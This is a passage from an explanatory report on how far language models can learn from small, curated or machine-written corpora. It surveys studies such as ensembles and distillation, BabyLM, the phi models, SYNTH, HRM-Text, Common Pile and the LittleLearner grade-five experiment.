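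They also found that replacing up to half of an English corpus with Python code didn't lower scores on the 19 tasks. They had 84 billion tokens, so this may not hold for a much smaller corpus. If it does, a developer could extend commissioned prose with an equal amount of existing code, though somebody would have to check the code too.

### Spending more computation on the same text

A developer with a very small corpus is limited more by text than by computation. "Pre-training under infinite compute" examines how much such a developer could gain by using far more computation. Kim and colleagues took 200 million tokens of web text and began with the usual approach of making more passes over the text and adding parameters. Both eventually made the models worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

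Kim and colleagues then increased weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A weight stays large only if many passages support it, so it is harder for the model to memorise individual passages. Developers commonly set weight decay to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that the best setting for their largest models was about 30 times higher, and with it the loss kept falling as they added parameters.

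Next they trained several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, forming what is called an ensemble. Adding models to an ensemble brought its loss towards a lower limit than enlarging a single model did. Running many models at once takes a lot of computation, so the team also had an ensemble of eight generate text and trained one new model on that text together with the original 200 million tokens. This technique, called distillation, kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage in a model an eighth of the size.

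The text generated for distillation came from models trained only on the same 200 million tokens, so it couldn't introduce material from other sources. Developers who want control over a commissioned corpus could use the same method to expand it without adding text from the web.

Researchers report such improvements as a data-efficiency factor, which is how many times more text a reference method would need to reach the same loss. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) recommends this measure because raw differences in loss are misleading.

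| Work | Different tokens used | Method | Data-efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (2025) | 200 million | Strong weight decay | 2.1, or 2.3 by extrapolation |
| Kim and colleagues (2025) | 200 million | Strong weight decay and an ensemble of five | 3.75, or 5.2 by extrapolation |
| Xu and colleagues (2026) | 200–400 million | Hiding random input tokens, on top of strong weight decay | About 1.3 |

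The extrapolated figures assume unlimited parameters and, in the second row, an unlimited number of models. The method that Xu and colleagues added trains a model on each passage twice, once normally and once with some of the earlier tokens hidden, so that the model relies less on incidental details.

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger factor, but with help from another model. They had Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rephrase each document in a 200-million-token corpus 32 times. Training on the original text and the rephrasings gave a factor of 1.48. Joining all the versions of a document into one very long document raised it to 1.64. It reached 1.80 when they instead split each original document into pieces and had Llama write reasoning to connect them. Llama had learned from the web, so these models were not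 really learning from 200 million tokens alone. Kim and colleagues are optimistic that a generator trained from scratch could do the same job, given enough text and computation, but testing this at the scale needed for a capable enough generator was too expensive for them.

The largest factor so far is 12.9, from Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*. They used the model and setting of the Slowrun challenge, which allows 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited computation. Most of the team work at Q Labs, which created the challenge. Their method repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and saves a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. They train most copies partly to match the predictions of the previous copy. They then combine the copies' predictions, using held-out text to decide how much each copy counts.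 Their main experiment produced 128 copies of a 1.8-billion-parameter model over 256 passes through the text, and a larger version used 960.

The factor of 12.9 isn't directly comparable with the others, because Slowrun uses a weaker reference method. An ordinary ensemble of eight models scores about 10 on the same scale, so the improvement over earlier techniques is closer to a factor of 1.3. Running the ensemble also takes more compute, because every copy has to process every token. Mandal and colleagues found that 16 copies did nearly as well as 128, but 16 is still a lot of models to run for one answer.

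These methods already repeat the text many times, so multiplying their factors by the gain from repetition would count repetition twice. The product is still useful as a very generous upper limit. If repetition made a billion tokens worth 16.4 billion, and these methods multiplied that by another 12.9, the corpus would be equivalent to about 210 billion tokens. That is under 1% of Marin's collection, but it would be enough to capture most of the improvement in the scaling law.

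It is also unclear whether the factors would hold in larger models. In the 2025 experiments, they held for corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens, which covers the size a developer might commission, but no single model had more than 1.4 billion parameters. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) studied repetition and paraphrasing in models of up to 600 million parameters, and found that extra computation made up for less of the missing text as models grew. If that continues, these methods would be least effective for the large models that people most want to use.

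These models have modest abilities. The best *q0* ensemble scored 49% on ARC-Easy, a school science test where guessing gets 25%. It scored 81% on SciQ, another science test with the same guessing rate, and 68% on PIQA, where guessing gets 50%. The best 1.4-billion-parameter model from Xu and colleagues scored 28% on a school reading-comprehension test where guessing gets 25%. These results are respectable for a hundred million tokens of web text, which is less than two copies of a large printed encyclopedia, but the models are far less capable than an assistant that can write software or explain a tax form.

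The techniques look more useful for adding a subject to a model already trained on web text. Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, and an ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% across three mathematics tests. A single model trained with standard settings on 73 billion tokens from the same collection averaged 39.2%. A developer who can afford only a few billion tokens on a subject might do well to buy them for adding that subject to a web-trained model.

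### What models learn from 100 million words

The BabyLM Challenge comes closer to a deliberately chosen corpus, since its organisers assemble the text instead of sampling the web. Its two standard tracks allow 100 million and 10 million words. Teams may make up to ten passes through the text and use as much computation as they like, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). Choshen and colleagues added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese for the 2026 round. The challenge aims partly to make training cheaper and partly to serve science. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that experiments on a model are more likely to apply to people if the model and people learn from similar amounts of language.

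*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports scores for four models trained on the 100-million-word corpus under the 2026 rules. The table shows the best of the four scores on each test.

| Test | What the model has to do | Best score | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair | 78.2% | 50% |
| BLiMP supplement | Make similar choices in questions and dialogue | 68.7% | 50% |
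| COMPS | Match things with their properties | 57.8% | 50% |
| EWoK | Apply basic knowledge of the world | 55.4% | 50% |
| PIQA | Choose what would work physically | 40.2% | 37.5% |
| Entity tracking | Keep track of things as they change | 22.3% | 20% |

The models had learned a fair amount of grammar, but they scored not far above chance on every test that required knowing about the world or following a situation. Some of these tests are unreliable at this scale. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* treats EWoK and entity tracking as secondary because their results seem noisier. It relies more on COMPS, but the best score there is only 58%.

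The corpus is probably one reason BabyLM models have limited knowledge. Conversation and children's stories contain few explanations of how things work, and nobody chose them to produce a knowledgeable model. The *q0* ensemble did well on science questions after training on a similar amount of general web text, although it used far more computation and was evaluated on different tests. Someone who commissioned 100 million words of clear factual prose could reasonably hope for a model with more knowledge than BabyLM models have, but that is still very little text to cover the subjects people ask assistants about.

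The earlier rounds also tested two ideas that seem suited to a deliberately written corpus. Many teams have ordered the training text from simple to hard, as a school would, but Warstadt and colleagues found only one case in the first round where this brought a significant improvement. Changes to the model's design and training objective helped more consistently, in that round and again in 2025. Teams also added pictures, so that the model could connect words with what they refer to. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry in the image-and-text track beat the organisers' baseline models.

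### The argument from children

Children are the best evidence that a learner can do well with little language. The cognitive scientist Michael Frank estimates that toddlers hear around 10 to 30 million words before they produce sentences. Wilkins (2026), in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, quotes him comparing this with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019: "If you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, you get a nonsense generator". The BabyLM scores help explain his remark. A model can learn to assign higher probability to grammatical sentences without learning enough about the world to produce sensible ones.

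A common reply is that children get much more than words. The psychologist Caroline Rowland argues in Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* that children learn through their bodies and senses and with other people, and that they look for experiences they can learn from, for example by crawling towards a new toy or pointing at something interesting. Even a well-written corpus can't give a model this kind of learning, because the text stays the same whatever the model has or hasn't understood. The disappointing results with pictures suggest that present models can't make up the difference just by receiving another kind of data. They don't refute Rowland's argument, though, since looking at captioned images is very different from handling objects and getting answers from a parent.

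Children also start with brains that evolution has shaped over millions of years, while a language model starts with random weights. The model may need some of the text in a large corpus to learn what a child inherits. If so, the number of words a child hears understates how many a model needs to learn a language from scratch.

The comparison with adults is more favourable to a small corpus. Someone who read for four hours every day for forty years, at 250 words a minute, would read about 880 million words, or 1.2 billion tokens. That is close to the size of corpus a rich developer could commission, and people have become excellent doctors and lawyers on much less reading. A billion well-chosen tokens can evidently contain enough information for a great deal of expertise. However, doctors and lawyers also practise, ask questions and have colleagues who correct them, and they begin reading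 with years of experience of the world.

The human case therefore makes it plausible that someone will eventually find a much more efficient way to learn from text, but it is no reason to think that today's training methods would work on a billion tokens. The improvements described above reduce the amount of text needed by a factor of about 5 to 13, depending on the baseline, while a large language model learns from thousands of times as much language as a child does, or more. Until researchers close much more of that gap, a developer who wants a broadly capable model will need far more text than people could be paid to write.

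## How far can selected or machine-written text replace the web?

Developers who want more deliberate text than they could pay people to write have to select it from existing text or have a model write it. Both cost much less. SYNTH, a machine-written dataset from the French AI company Pleias, contains about 41 billion words, or 75 billion tokens. At the Britannica price, those words would have cost $33 billion. According to the company's announcement, *SYNTH* (2025), the whole project took 20,000 hours on H100 chips. That would cost about $40,000 at a typical rental price of $2 an hour.

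### From children's stories to textbooks

In 2023, the Microsoft researchers Eldan and Li built the TinyStories dataset by having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old would know. Because a chatbot's stories tend to be alike, they also required each story to include a few randomly chosen words. Models with under 10 million parameters, trained from scratch on TinyStories, could write only children's stories, but they could write several paragraphs of fluent and consistent English. The smallest version of GPT-2, with more than ten times as many parameters, rarely managed that. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) describes TinyStories as the result that started the shift towards synthetic pretraining text.

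Microsoft's phi models applied the idea to more useful subjects. For phi-1, a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters, the team selected about 6 billion tokens of instructive code from the web and had GPT-3.5 write another billion tokens of textbooks and exercises. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the short programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, more than many much larger models did at the time. For phi-1.5, which is the same size, the team added about 20 billion tokens of synthetic textbook prose on general knowledge and common sense. They reported that it matched models five times its size on language tasks.

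Critics suspected that the phi models had been trained on benchmark problems or close copies of them. Some users found that phi-1.5 solved benchmark problems but made mistakes when they changed the numbers or layout. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need*, a satirical paper, claimed perfect scores for a model with a million parameters. Microsoft had some evidence against the suspicion, because its team had removed every phi-1 exercise that resembled a HumanEval problem, over 40% of the exercises, and the retrained model still beat a much larger rival. In 2024, however, researchers at Scale AI wrote new problems in the style of the GSM8K mathematics benchmark, and the phi models did systematically worse on them than on the originals, though they still solved many.

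Microsoft hadn't released the synthetic text, so outsiders couldn't settle whether it was contaminated with benchmark questions. Contamination is also harder to detect in synthetic text than in web text. A model trained on a benchmark can generate close paraphrases of its questions, which a search for identical wording will miss.

Microsoft moved away from relying on synthetic textbooks. A version of phi-1.5 that also trained on filtered web text scored higher on coding and mathematics, and phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from late 2024, trained on about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic, rewritten and ordinary web text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues note in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) that the phi-4 team credited synthetic text with improving reasoning, while acknowledging weaker factual grounding and a greater risk of invented facts.

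By then most developers preferred to have models rewrite web pages rather than write new text from scratch. The DatologyAI team call this the dominant approach of 2025 and list Kimi K2, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers reported using it or benefiting from it. NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC* describes a 6.3-trillion-token web dataset that includes 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a Russian-made base model whose developers added 200 billion tokens of rewrites to 245 billion tokens of web text about programming. The rewrites were in seven styles, such as textbook, blog and lecture notes, and scores on most programming tests improved. Developers therefore use phi-style data mostly as one part of a very large corpus. Vintage Data's *Synthetic Pretraining*, an essay by Langlais, one of the makers of SYNTH, describes practices ranging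 from small additions of reasoning text to fully synthetic training, but few developers have trained entirely on synthetic text.

### Rewritten text works best alongside the original web

Kang and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison, training over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They took their web text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without filtering it for quality. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrote some of these pages as clear, Wikipedia-like prose or as questions and answers. It also wrote new textbook chapters on topics taken from the archive. The researchers measured each model's loss on a varied collection of English text.

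Models trained only on rewritten pages did no better than models trained on the unfiltered web, and models trained only on textbooks did notably worse. Mixtures did much better. A model trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text could reach the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when the training budget was large. Kang and colleagues suggest this is partly because words that are common in the test text but rare in the training text raise the loss, and none of their training sets covered all such words. They also projected that purely rewritten text would fall behind web text for larger models.

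Testing a model's loss on varied human writing rewards breadth, which may put synthetic text at a disadvantage. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) used 22 tests of ability instead and got a similar result. They took web pages that had passed basic filters and prompted Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a large Meta model, to work out each page's purpose and write a better version. A classifier picked the best 10% of the original pages and the best 10% of the rewrites. In the table, 0% corresponds to guessing and 100% to a perfect score.

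| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best original pages | 28.9% | 36.2% | 42.0% |
| Best rewrites only | 27.0% | 31.7% | Not tested |
| Both | 29.9% | 36.4% | 44.5% |
| Twice as many of the best original pages | 29.4% | 36.9% | 42.5% |

Training on rewrites alone gave worse results than training on original pages, and the gap was wider for the larger of the two models. Mixing the two gave better results than original pages alone at every size, though at 3 billion parameters the improvement was negligible until the team changed the proportions to 60% original and 40% rewritten, which scored 37.5%. About 82% of the rewrites in the mixture came from pages that the filter would otherwise have discarded, so the method made more of the web usable but still depended on it.

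DatologyAI reports the most striking reduction in training data. The company sells data curation, and its paper presents one of its own products, BeyondWeb, a method that rewrites good web pages in various formats and styles. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with BeyondWeb text needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the score that the same kind of model reached after 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, an open web dataset. After 180 billion tokens each, the BeyondWeb model averaged 63.7% on 14 tests and the RedPajama model averaged 56.6%.

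RedPajama is a weak baseline because its makers did very little curation, whereas BeyondWeb started from carefully selected pages. The 7.7-fold saving therefore reflects both better selection and rewriting. The saving was 2.7-fold against NVIDIA's synthetic text, which also came from selected pages. The comparisons used 60% ordinary RedPajama text and 40% synthetic text, so they don't show that a model could be trained on synthetic text alone.

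A model's performance depends a good deal on the format of the rewrites it is trained on. For *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and scored them on 12 tests. Training on DCLM, the best web dataset, gave an average score of 13.77. An even mix of web text and rewrites scored higher when the rewrites were mathematics problems (15.31), tables (14.83), lists of frequently asked questions (14.45) or tutorials (14.30). Most of the older rewriting methods, including summaries and Wikipedia-style prose, scored slightly lower than DCLM. The team used these results to build FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens.

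In the same study, two existing datasets written largely by models did badly. Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories, scored 10.33, and SYNTH scored 10.03. Both were only a little better than the 8.83 scored by web pages that a classifier had rated lowest for educational value. Tests after 21 billion tokens of training may not suit SYNTH, since its makers designed it for reasoning and trained on it for much longer. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a dataset only by its makers' preferred tests.

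One clear advantage of writing text over selecting it is that developers can plan the order in which a model sees the text. Attempts to sort ordinary text from easy to hard have mostly had disappointing results, including in the BabyLM Challenge. *Generative Curriculum Learning* (Maini, 2026) tested one method that raised scores by 6 percentage points on one corpus and lowered them by the same amount on another. Maini then had a model rewrite mathematics problems for each school grade from 1 to 7. Training on these problems in grade order beat training on them in random order by 3 to 6 points on two mathematics tests, and the approach also worked for code. An existing corpus may lack material for some steps, which a generated corpus can include.

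### The most capable models trained on little text

Pleias relied least on the web as a direct source. It began with about 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors consider vital for any encyclopedia. Fine-tuned models turned these into questions, worked solutions, conversations, creative writing and editing exercises. These models were given information that the model trained on this text would not have, such as the final answer to a mathematics problem, but wrote out the reasoning as if they had not been given it. About a fifth of the text is in languages other than English, and the team left out computer code.

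Pleias trained two models on fewer than 200 billion tokens from SYNTH. Baguettotron has 321 million parameters and, according to Pleias, had the best scores for its size on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and finding information across documents. Monad has only 56 million parameters and scored better than chance on the same tests. These results are impressive for models small enough to run on a cheap phone, but Pleias acknowledges that fully synthetic training won't yet produce a "gpt-5 at home".

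HRM-Text (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a stronger model with one billion parameters, trained from scratch for about $1,500 on 40 billion unique tokens, with some repetition. It scored 60.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing gets 25%, and 84.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Olmo3-7B, which trained on 6 trillion tokens, scored 65.8% and 75.5%. If these scores reflect general ability, they are the best evidence so far that a model can do well with a corpus much smaller than the web.

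The text was only part of the reason. Wang and colleagues trained the model only on pairs of instructions and responses, and had it predict just the responses instead of every token. They let each token in an instruction draw on the whole instruction, not only the earlier tokens. They also used a recurrent design, which passes activations through the same layers several times before giving an output. The table shows how much each change added for the same amount of computation.

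| Model and training method | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, predicting every token | 40.6% | 48.4% |
| Standard model, predicting responses only | 47.7% | 69.8% |
| The same, with the whole instruction visible | 53.2% | 75.1% |
| Recurrent model, with both changes | 60.7% | 84.5% |

A standard model trained in the usual way on this text scored only 16 points above guessing on MMLU. Better training methods added more than 16 further points without any new text.

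The scores probably overstate HRM-Text's general ability, though, because much of its training collection consists of academic datasets recast as instructions, including practice questions for several of the same tests. One mathematics dataset grew out of the training problems for GSM8K and MATH, which are both among the benchmarks. Using practice questions isn't cheating, and other developers do it too, but a model trained on little else may do better on exams than on work that looks different. Wang and colleagues also checked whether passages from the test questions themselves appeared in the training text. They found a significant effect only on DROP, a reading comprehension test, and even there the model scored 81.1% on uncontaminated questions, close to its overall 82.2%. Nobody has shown that HRM-Text could hold a long conversation or write a substantial program.

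Wang and colleagues say that factual knowledge depends more than reasoning does on the size of the model and the breadth of its training text. They suggest a compact reasoning model that would look up facts elsewhere. A small corpus seems better suited to training such a model than to teaching a general assistant everything it needs to know.

Academic projects paid crowd workers to write many of the questions and answers in some of the datasets behind HRM-Text. Its training data is therefore closer to a commissioned corpus than that of most other models. However, commissioning all 40 billion tokens at the Britannica price would cost about $24 billion.

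### What openly licensed text can do

A developer might also select text for its legal status. In 2025, a team including Kandpal and Raffel released the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of text in the public domain or under open licences. It draws on 30 sources, including research papers, old books, government documents, computer code and educational material. The team used it to train two Comma models with 7 billion parameters each, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

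The Comma models performed about as well as Meta's first two generations of 7-billion-parameter Llama models, which were trained on similar amounts of text that was not limited to open licenses. The Comma models did well on academic knowledge and code but less well on some tests of common sense, perhaps because openly licensed collections contain fewer blogs and casual accounts of daily life. A newer Qwen model of similar size, trained on about 36 trillion tokens, clearly outperformed both the Comma and Llama models.

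Comma therefore shows that developers can leave out much of the web for reasons unrelated to capability and still match an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to leave text out for safety reasons. But a trillion tokens is a thousand times more than even a rich developer could commission, and openly licensed text can still be harmful, since many old books contain views that developers wouldn't want a chatbot to repeat.

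### Better text and more text

*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) found that strict web filters discard a lot of good text. One such filter, DCLM's, keeps only about a tenth of the pages that have passed basic checks. Developers normally use simple rules to extract the text from a web page's code, then classifiers that need little compute to decide whether to keep it. Liang replaced both steps with a language model that was given the raw page and a written description of useful training text. The model either turned the page into clean text or discarded it.

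This method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC from the same web pages. Models with up to 2.9 billion parameters trained on these tokens had a loss up to 12.9% lower than those trained on either older dataset. The loss was measured in bits per byte, so differences in how models split text into tokens don't affect the comparison. Running a large model on every web page would be too expensive, so Liang trained a chain of small classifiers to imitate it. Their decisions to keep or discard a page matched the large model's 94.6% of the time, and Liang used them to build a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens.

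In this case, better curation kept more of the web. Developers could also change the written description to exclude text for other reasons, including safety. Liang's experiments tested capability, so they don't show how reliably the method would exclude such text.

Curation has made training more efficient. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. At their largest computing budget, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while the newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The datasets differed in size as well as quality. The 2019 dataset had about 9 billion tokens, all from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, while the newest drew on scrapes of the whole web with much better filtering.

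That 12-fold improvement doesn't mean that a twelfth of the text is enough. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026), a theoretical analysis based on a very simple model, finds that curation can either make a better final model possible or just get a model to the same level sooner. Most of the headline savings, including DatologyAI's 7.7-fold figure, measure how soon a model reaches a particular score. A developer with a small corpus needs a good final model, and learning faster at first helps little if the model soon runs out of things to learn.

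Several studies have tested whether it is better to repeat a small amount of excellent text or use a larger amount of mediocre text.

- In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), the researchers started with the top 1% of a collection, 26 million tokens, then relaxed the threshold in steps to as much as 982 million. Accepting slightly worse text consistently beat repeating the best.
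- *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that a single pass through unfiltered text beat repeated passes through strictly filtered text. A moderate filter with some repetition was probably better than either.
- *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes experiments in which the best filter, given enough computation, could be no filter at all.
- *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) points the other way. Models trained repeatedly on a dense selection of German text kept a clear lead over models that saw fresh random text, well beyond the four passes that are usually safe. Doubling the training of a 1-billion-parameter model from 100 billion to 200 billion tokens raised its average score by another 2.08 points.

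Model size may explain some of the disagreement. Patel and Han argue that a small model has little capacity, so its developers have to choose its training text carefully, whereas a large model can train on poor text and still learn what is useful. Very strict filtering would also force developers of a large model to repeat the remaining text dozens of times. If they are right, experiments on small models make small corpora look better than they would be for the models people most want to use. However, Patel and Han didn't test their argument on large models.

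Developers of larger models seem to agree. The Marin team keeps relatively low-quality text because, as Held puts it, much of the input a model gets in the world "will be messy". *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that common filtering rules would have removed 80–88% of the model's web text on science, code and mathematics. That was 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of the unique tokens in the training mixture. Beam's developers used separate rules for each subject instead.

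Data quality mostly complements quantity and replaces only some of it. A corpus of a few hundred billion well-chosen and partly rewritten tokens could probably produce a useful model with a few billion parameters. There is much less reason to expect that from one or two billion tokens, however good they are.

### Learning from the web at second hand

Claims about small synthetic corpora usually leave out the text used to train the generating model. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, and Nguyen and colleagues used a later model in the same series to produce 7.2 billion tokens of rewrites for their smallest experiment. The generating model was therefore trained on about 2,000 times as much text as the small corpus contained. If the new model learned good explanations from these rewrites, it could do so because the generating model had already learned from the web how to explain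 things.

How serious this is depends on where the information comes from. A model that writes a textbook chapter from just a topic has to draw every fact from its training. When it rewrites a Wikipedia article, most of the facts should come from the article, and the model adds wording, examples and perhaps reasoning.

Larger generators usually don't produce better training text, which suggests that the new model isn't mainly absorbing the generator's knowledge. Kang and colleagues saw no reliable benefit from generators above about 8 billion parameters, and the DatologyAI team saw little above 3 billion. In the experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, rewrites by a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model gave a score of 15.31, and rewrites by a 27-billion-parameter Gemma gave 14.76. The DatologyAI team also found that having a model summarise web pages worked as well as Cosmopedia, whose generator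 wrote whole documents from prompts. Much of the benefit seems to come from packing information more densely.

But a small generator may still have been trained on a large corpus. Google trained even the 1-billion-parameter Gemma on about 2 trillion tokens. These comparisons show that the generator doesn't have to be large, but they provide almost no evidence about how much training text it needs.

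Some evidence suggests that synthetic text can help without an outside teacher. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) paired related documents in a corpus, trained a model to write one from the other, and used it to generate more text for pretraining. The generator learned only from the corpus it was expanding. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the combined text did better than one trained on repeats of the original, but not as well as one trained on far more real text. Kim and colleagues likewise improved a model with text from an ensemble that had seen only the same 200 million tokens. The principle is sound, but the first experiment used large amounts of web text and the second produced models with modest abilities. Nobody has yet trained a generator solely on a billion tokens of commissioned prose and used it to build a capable assistant.

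Selection has a milder version of the problem. DCLM's classifier was trained partly on synthetic instructions as examples of good text, and the classifier that Niklaus and colleagues used relies on a Llama model's ratings. A web-trained model helps to choose the text but doesn't write it, so very little of what the model learned can get into the corpus.

Human writers also learn from others, and a developer who only wants a cheap and capable model has no reason to object to text written with the help of web-trained models. But that help limits what the results can prove. HRM-Text and SYNTH show that a model can learn a lot from tens of billions of tokens when web-trained models have already prepared much of the text. They don't show that the same number of tokens from human writers would work as well, or that AI could have reached this point without the web. Anyone who claims data efficiency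 should report which models helped write the corpus and how much text those models had trained on. The generator may also pass on its traits along with its facts, which is a safety concern.

### No leading model is known to rest on a small corpus alone

What leading AI companies and others have published points to very large training corpora, with synthetic text as an addition. Beam's mixture contains nearly 14 trillion tokens. *UberWeb* (2026) reports that Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model, used a curated corpus of 20 trillion tokens for only part of its pretraining. Even a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, which Wang and colleagues compared with HRM-Text, was trained on 36 trillion. However, the leading companies disclose so little that outsiders can't rule out that one of their models relies on a small corpus.

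Hall (2026) writes in *There is no posttraining data commons* that recent open models still rely on the public web, while the largest companies seem to have moved from Common Crawl to their own crawlers. More than half of crawler traffic is now for AI, according to figures Hall cites from the network company Cloudflare. Some of those crawlers fetch pages to answer users' questions, but companies would be unlikely to collect so much of the web if they had found a way to do without it.

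Fully synthetic training is used for narrower jobs. Pleias now sells synthetic data for specialised models, and used it to train a 600-million-parameter model for the operator of the Paris metro. The model identifies safety problems in passengers' messages, and Pleias says the model does this better than closed models 200 times its size. A transport operator can list most of what such a model has to know, which is much harder for a general assistant.

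## What can a model not do when a subject was left out of its corpus?

Nobody can list everything a general assistant needs to know, so anyone who writes or selects its corpus will leave subjects out, some deliberately and others by oversight. How much this matters depends on whether the model can infer the missing material from the rest of its corpus, or learn it later from a prompt or a little more training. It is hard to judge this from ordinary models, because when one solves a seemingly new problem, its corpus may have contained something very similar, and nobody can search trillions of tokens well enough to rule that out.

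Researchers have therefore trained models only on text with known limits, such as elementary school material or text from before a certain year.

### A model that stops at fifth grade

Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, trained models on text suited to American children up to Grade 5, when most are ten or eleven. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and cut it to 88 billion tokens in five stages:

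1. They discarded documents in which more than 5% of the words were ones that people typically learn after the age of 12.
2. A fast classifier sorted the remaining documents by school level. The team trained it on a sample labelled by Google's Gemini, because having Gemini label the whole collection would have cost about $46 million.
3. A classifier 50 times as expensive to run checked the 266 million documents on which the first two stages agreed.
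4. Fixed rules removed documents containing algebra or advanced notation, such as exponents and integral signs.
5. The team dropped documents containing words typical of higher grades. They scored each word by log₂(*r*₁/*r*₂), where *r*₁ is how often it occurs in the higher-grade text and *r*₂ how often it occurs in the elementary text. A word eight times as common in the higher-grade text scores 3.

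In a test on 460 passages from textbooks and reading lists, the filter let through nothing above Grade 5, but it also rejected about 65% of the elementary passages. The team searched the finished corpus for 126 technical phrases, such as "kinetic energy", and found at least one in 0.09% of passages. If those passages are of average length, they contain about 80 million tokens. Most of them probably mention an advanced idea without explaining it.

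Li and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters on this corpus. For each size, they also trained a control on unfiltered FineWeb-Edu with the same design, method and number of tokens, so any difference between the two models should come from the corpus.

LittleLearner's answers to elementary questions are simple and mostly correct. For example, it wrote that gravity "is the force that pulls everything down". Its answers on other subjects are made up. It described Schrödinger's cat as "a cat with two faces" and E = mc² as, among other things, the name of a Star Wars character. Leaving a subject out didn't lead the model to reply that it doesn't know. These answers came from the base model, though, and post-training might teach it to do so.

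The team used synthetic problems matched to each school grade's standards to find where the model's mathematical ability ended. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem, the 5-billion-parameter model could solve nearly everything the control could up to Grade 3, and it roughly kept pace through Grade 6. At Grade 8 it fell well behind, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. It solved fewer than half as many problems as the control according to the main text, and about two thirds as many according to an appendix. Harder English doesn't explain the drop, because the problems above Grade 5 had almost the same reading level as the elementary ones.

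The control did better than LittleLearner on the harder problems, but it wasn't good at them either. In a side experiment with 2-billion-parameter models that read numbers one digit at a time, the control solved 10.3% of problems above Grade 5 on the first attempt and LittleLearner solved 1.8%.

### What size, later training and worked examples changed

Larger models did much better on elementary problems. At the smallest size, LittleLearner beat its control on these problems, perhaps because none of its limited capacity went to algebra or calculus, but this advantage disappeared as the models grew. Size helped somewhat in Grades 6 and 7, where many problems resemble elementary arithmetic, but Grade 8 scores stayed close to zero at all three sizes.

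Li and colleagues post-trained LittleLearner and the control with instruction tuning, followed by reinforcement learning. Both improved on elementary problems. Above Grade 5, LittleLearner improved only slightly and the control considerably more, so the gap between them widened. Including harder questions in LittleLearner's reinforcement learning made no difference.

Finally, the team put three worked examples in the prompt. The table shows the share of problems that the instruction-tuned 5-billion-parameter model solved with each style of example.

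| Examples in the prompt | Up to Grade 5 | Above Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 6.0% |
| Solutions in full sentences | 36.8% | 5.9% |
| Solutions in equations only | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Final answers only | 9.2% | 0.2% |

The model copied the length and style of the examples. Terse examples hurt its performance because it stopped writing out its own steps. Explaining the method in the prompt instead of showing examples had no effect.

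On the project's website, Li and colleagues summarise these results as "Elicitation, not acquisition", meaning that the methods brought out what the corpus had taught and added little to it. That is a fair description of what they tried, but the scale was small. The instruction tuning used about 46 million tokens, and LittleLearner's share of it was all elementary material. One version of the reinforcement learning included harder questions, but this kind of training doesn't supply solutions. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely, so there is nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails.

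The team also repeatedly filtered the training problems, keeping only those the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so any Grade 8 problem it never solved would have dropped out. Apart from the explanations in prompts, nobody tried to teach LittleLearner Grade 8 mathematics.

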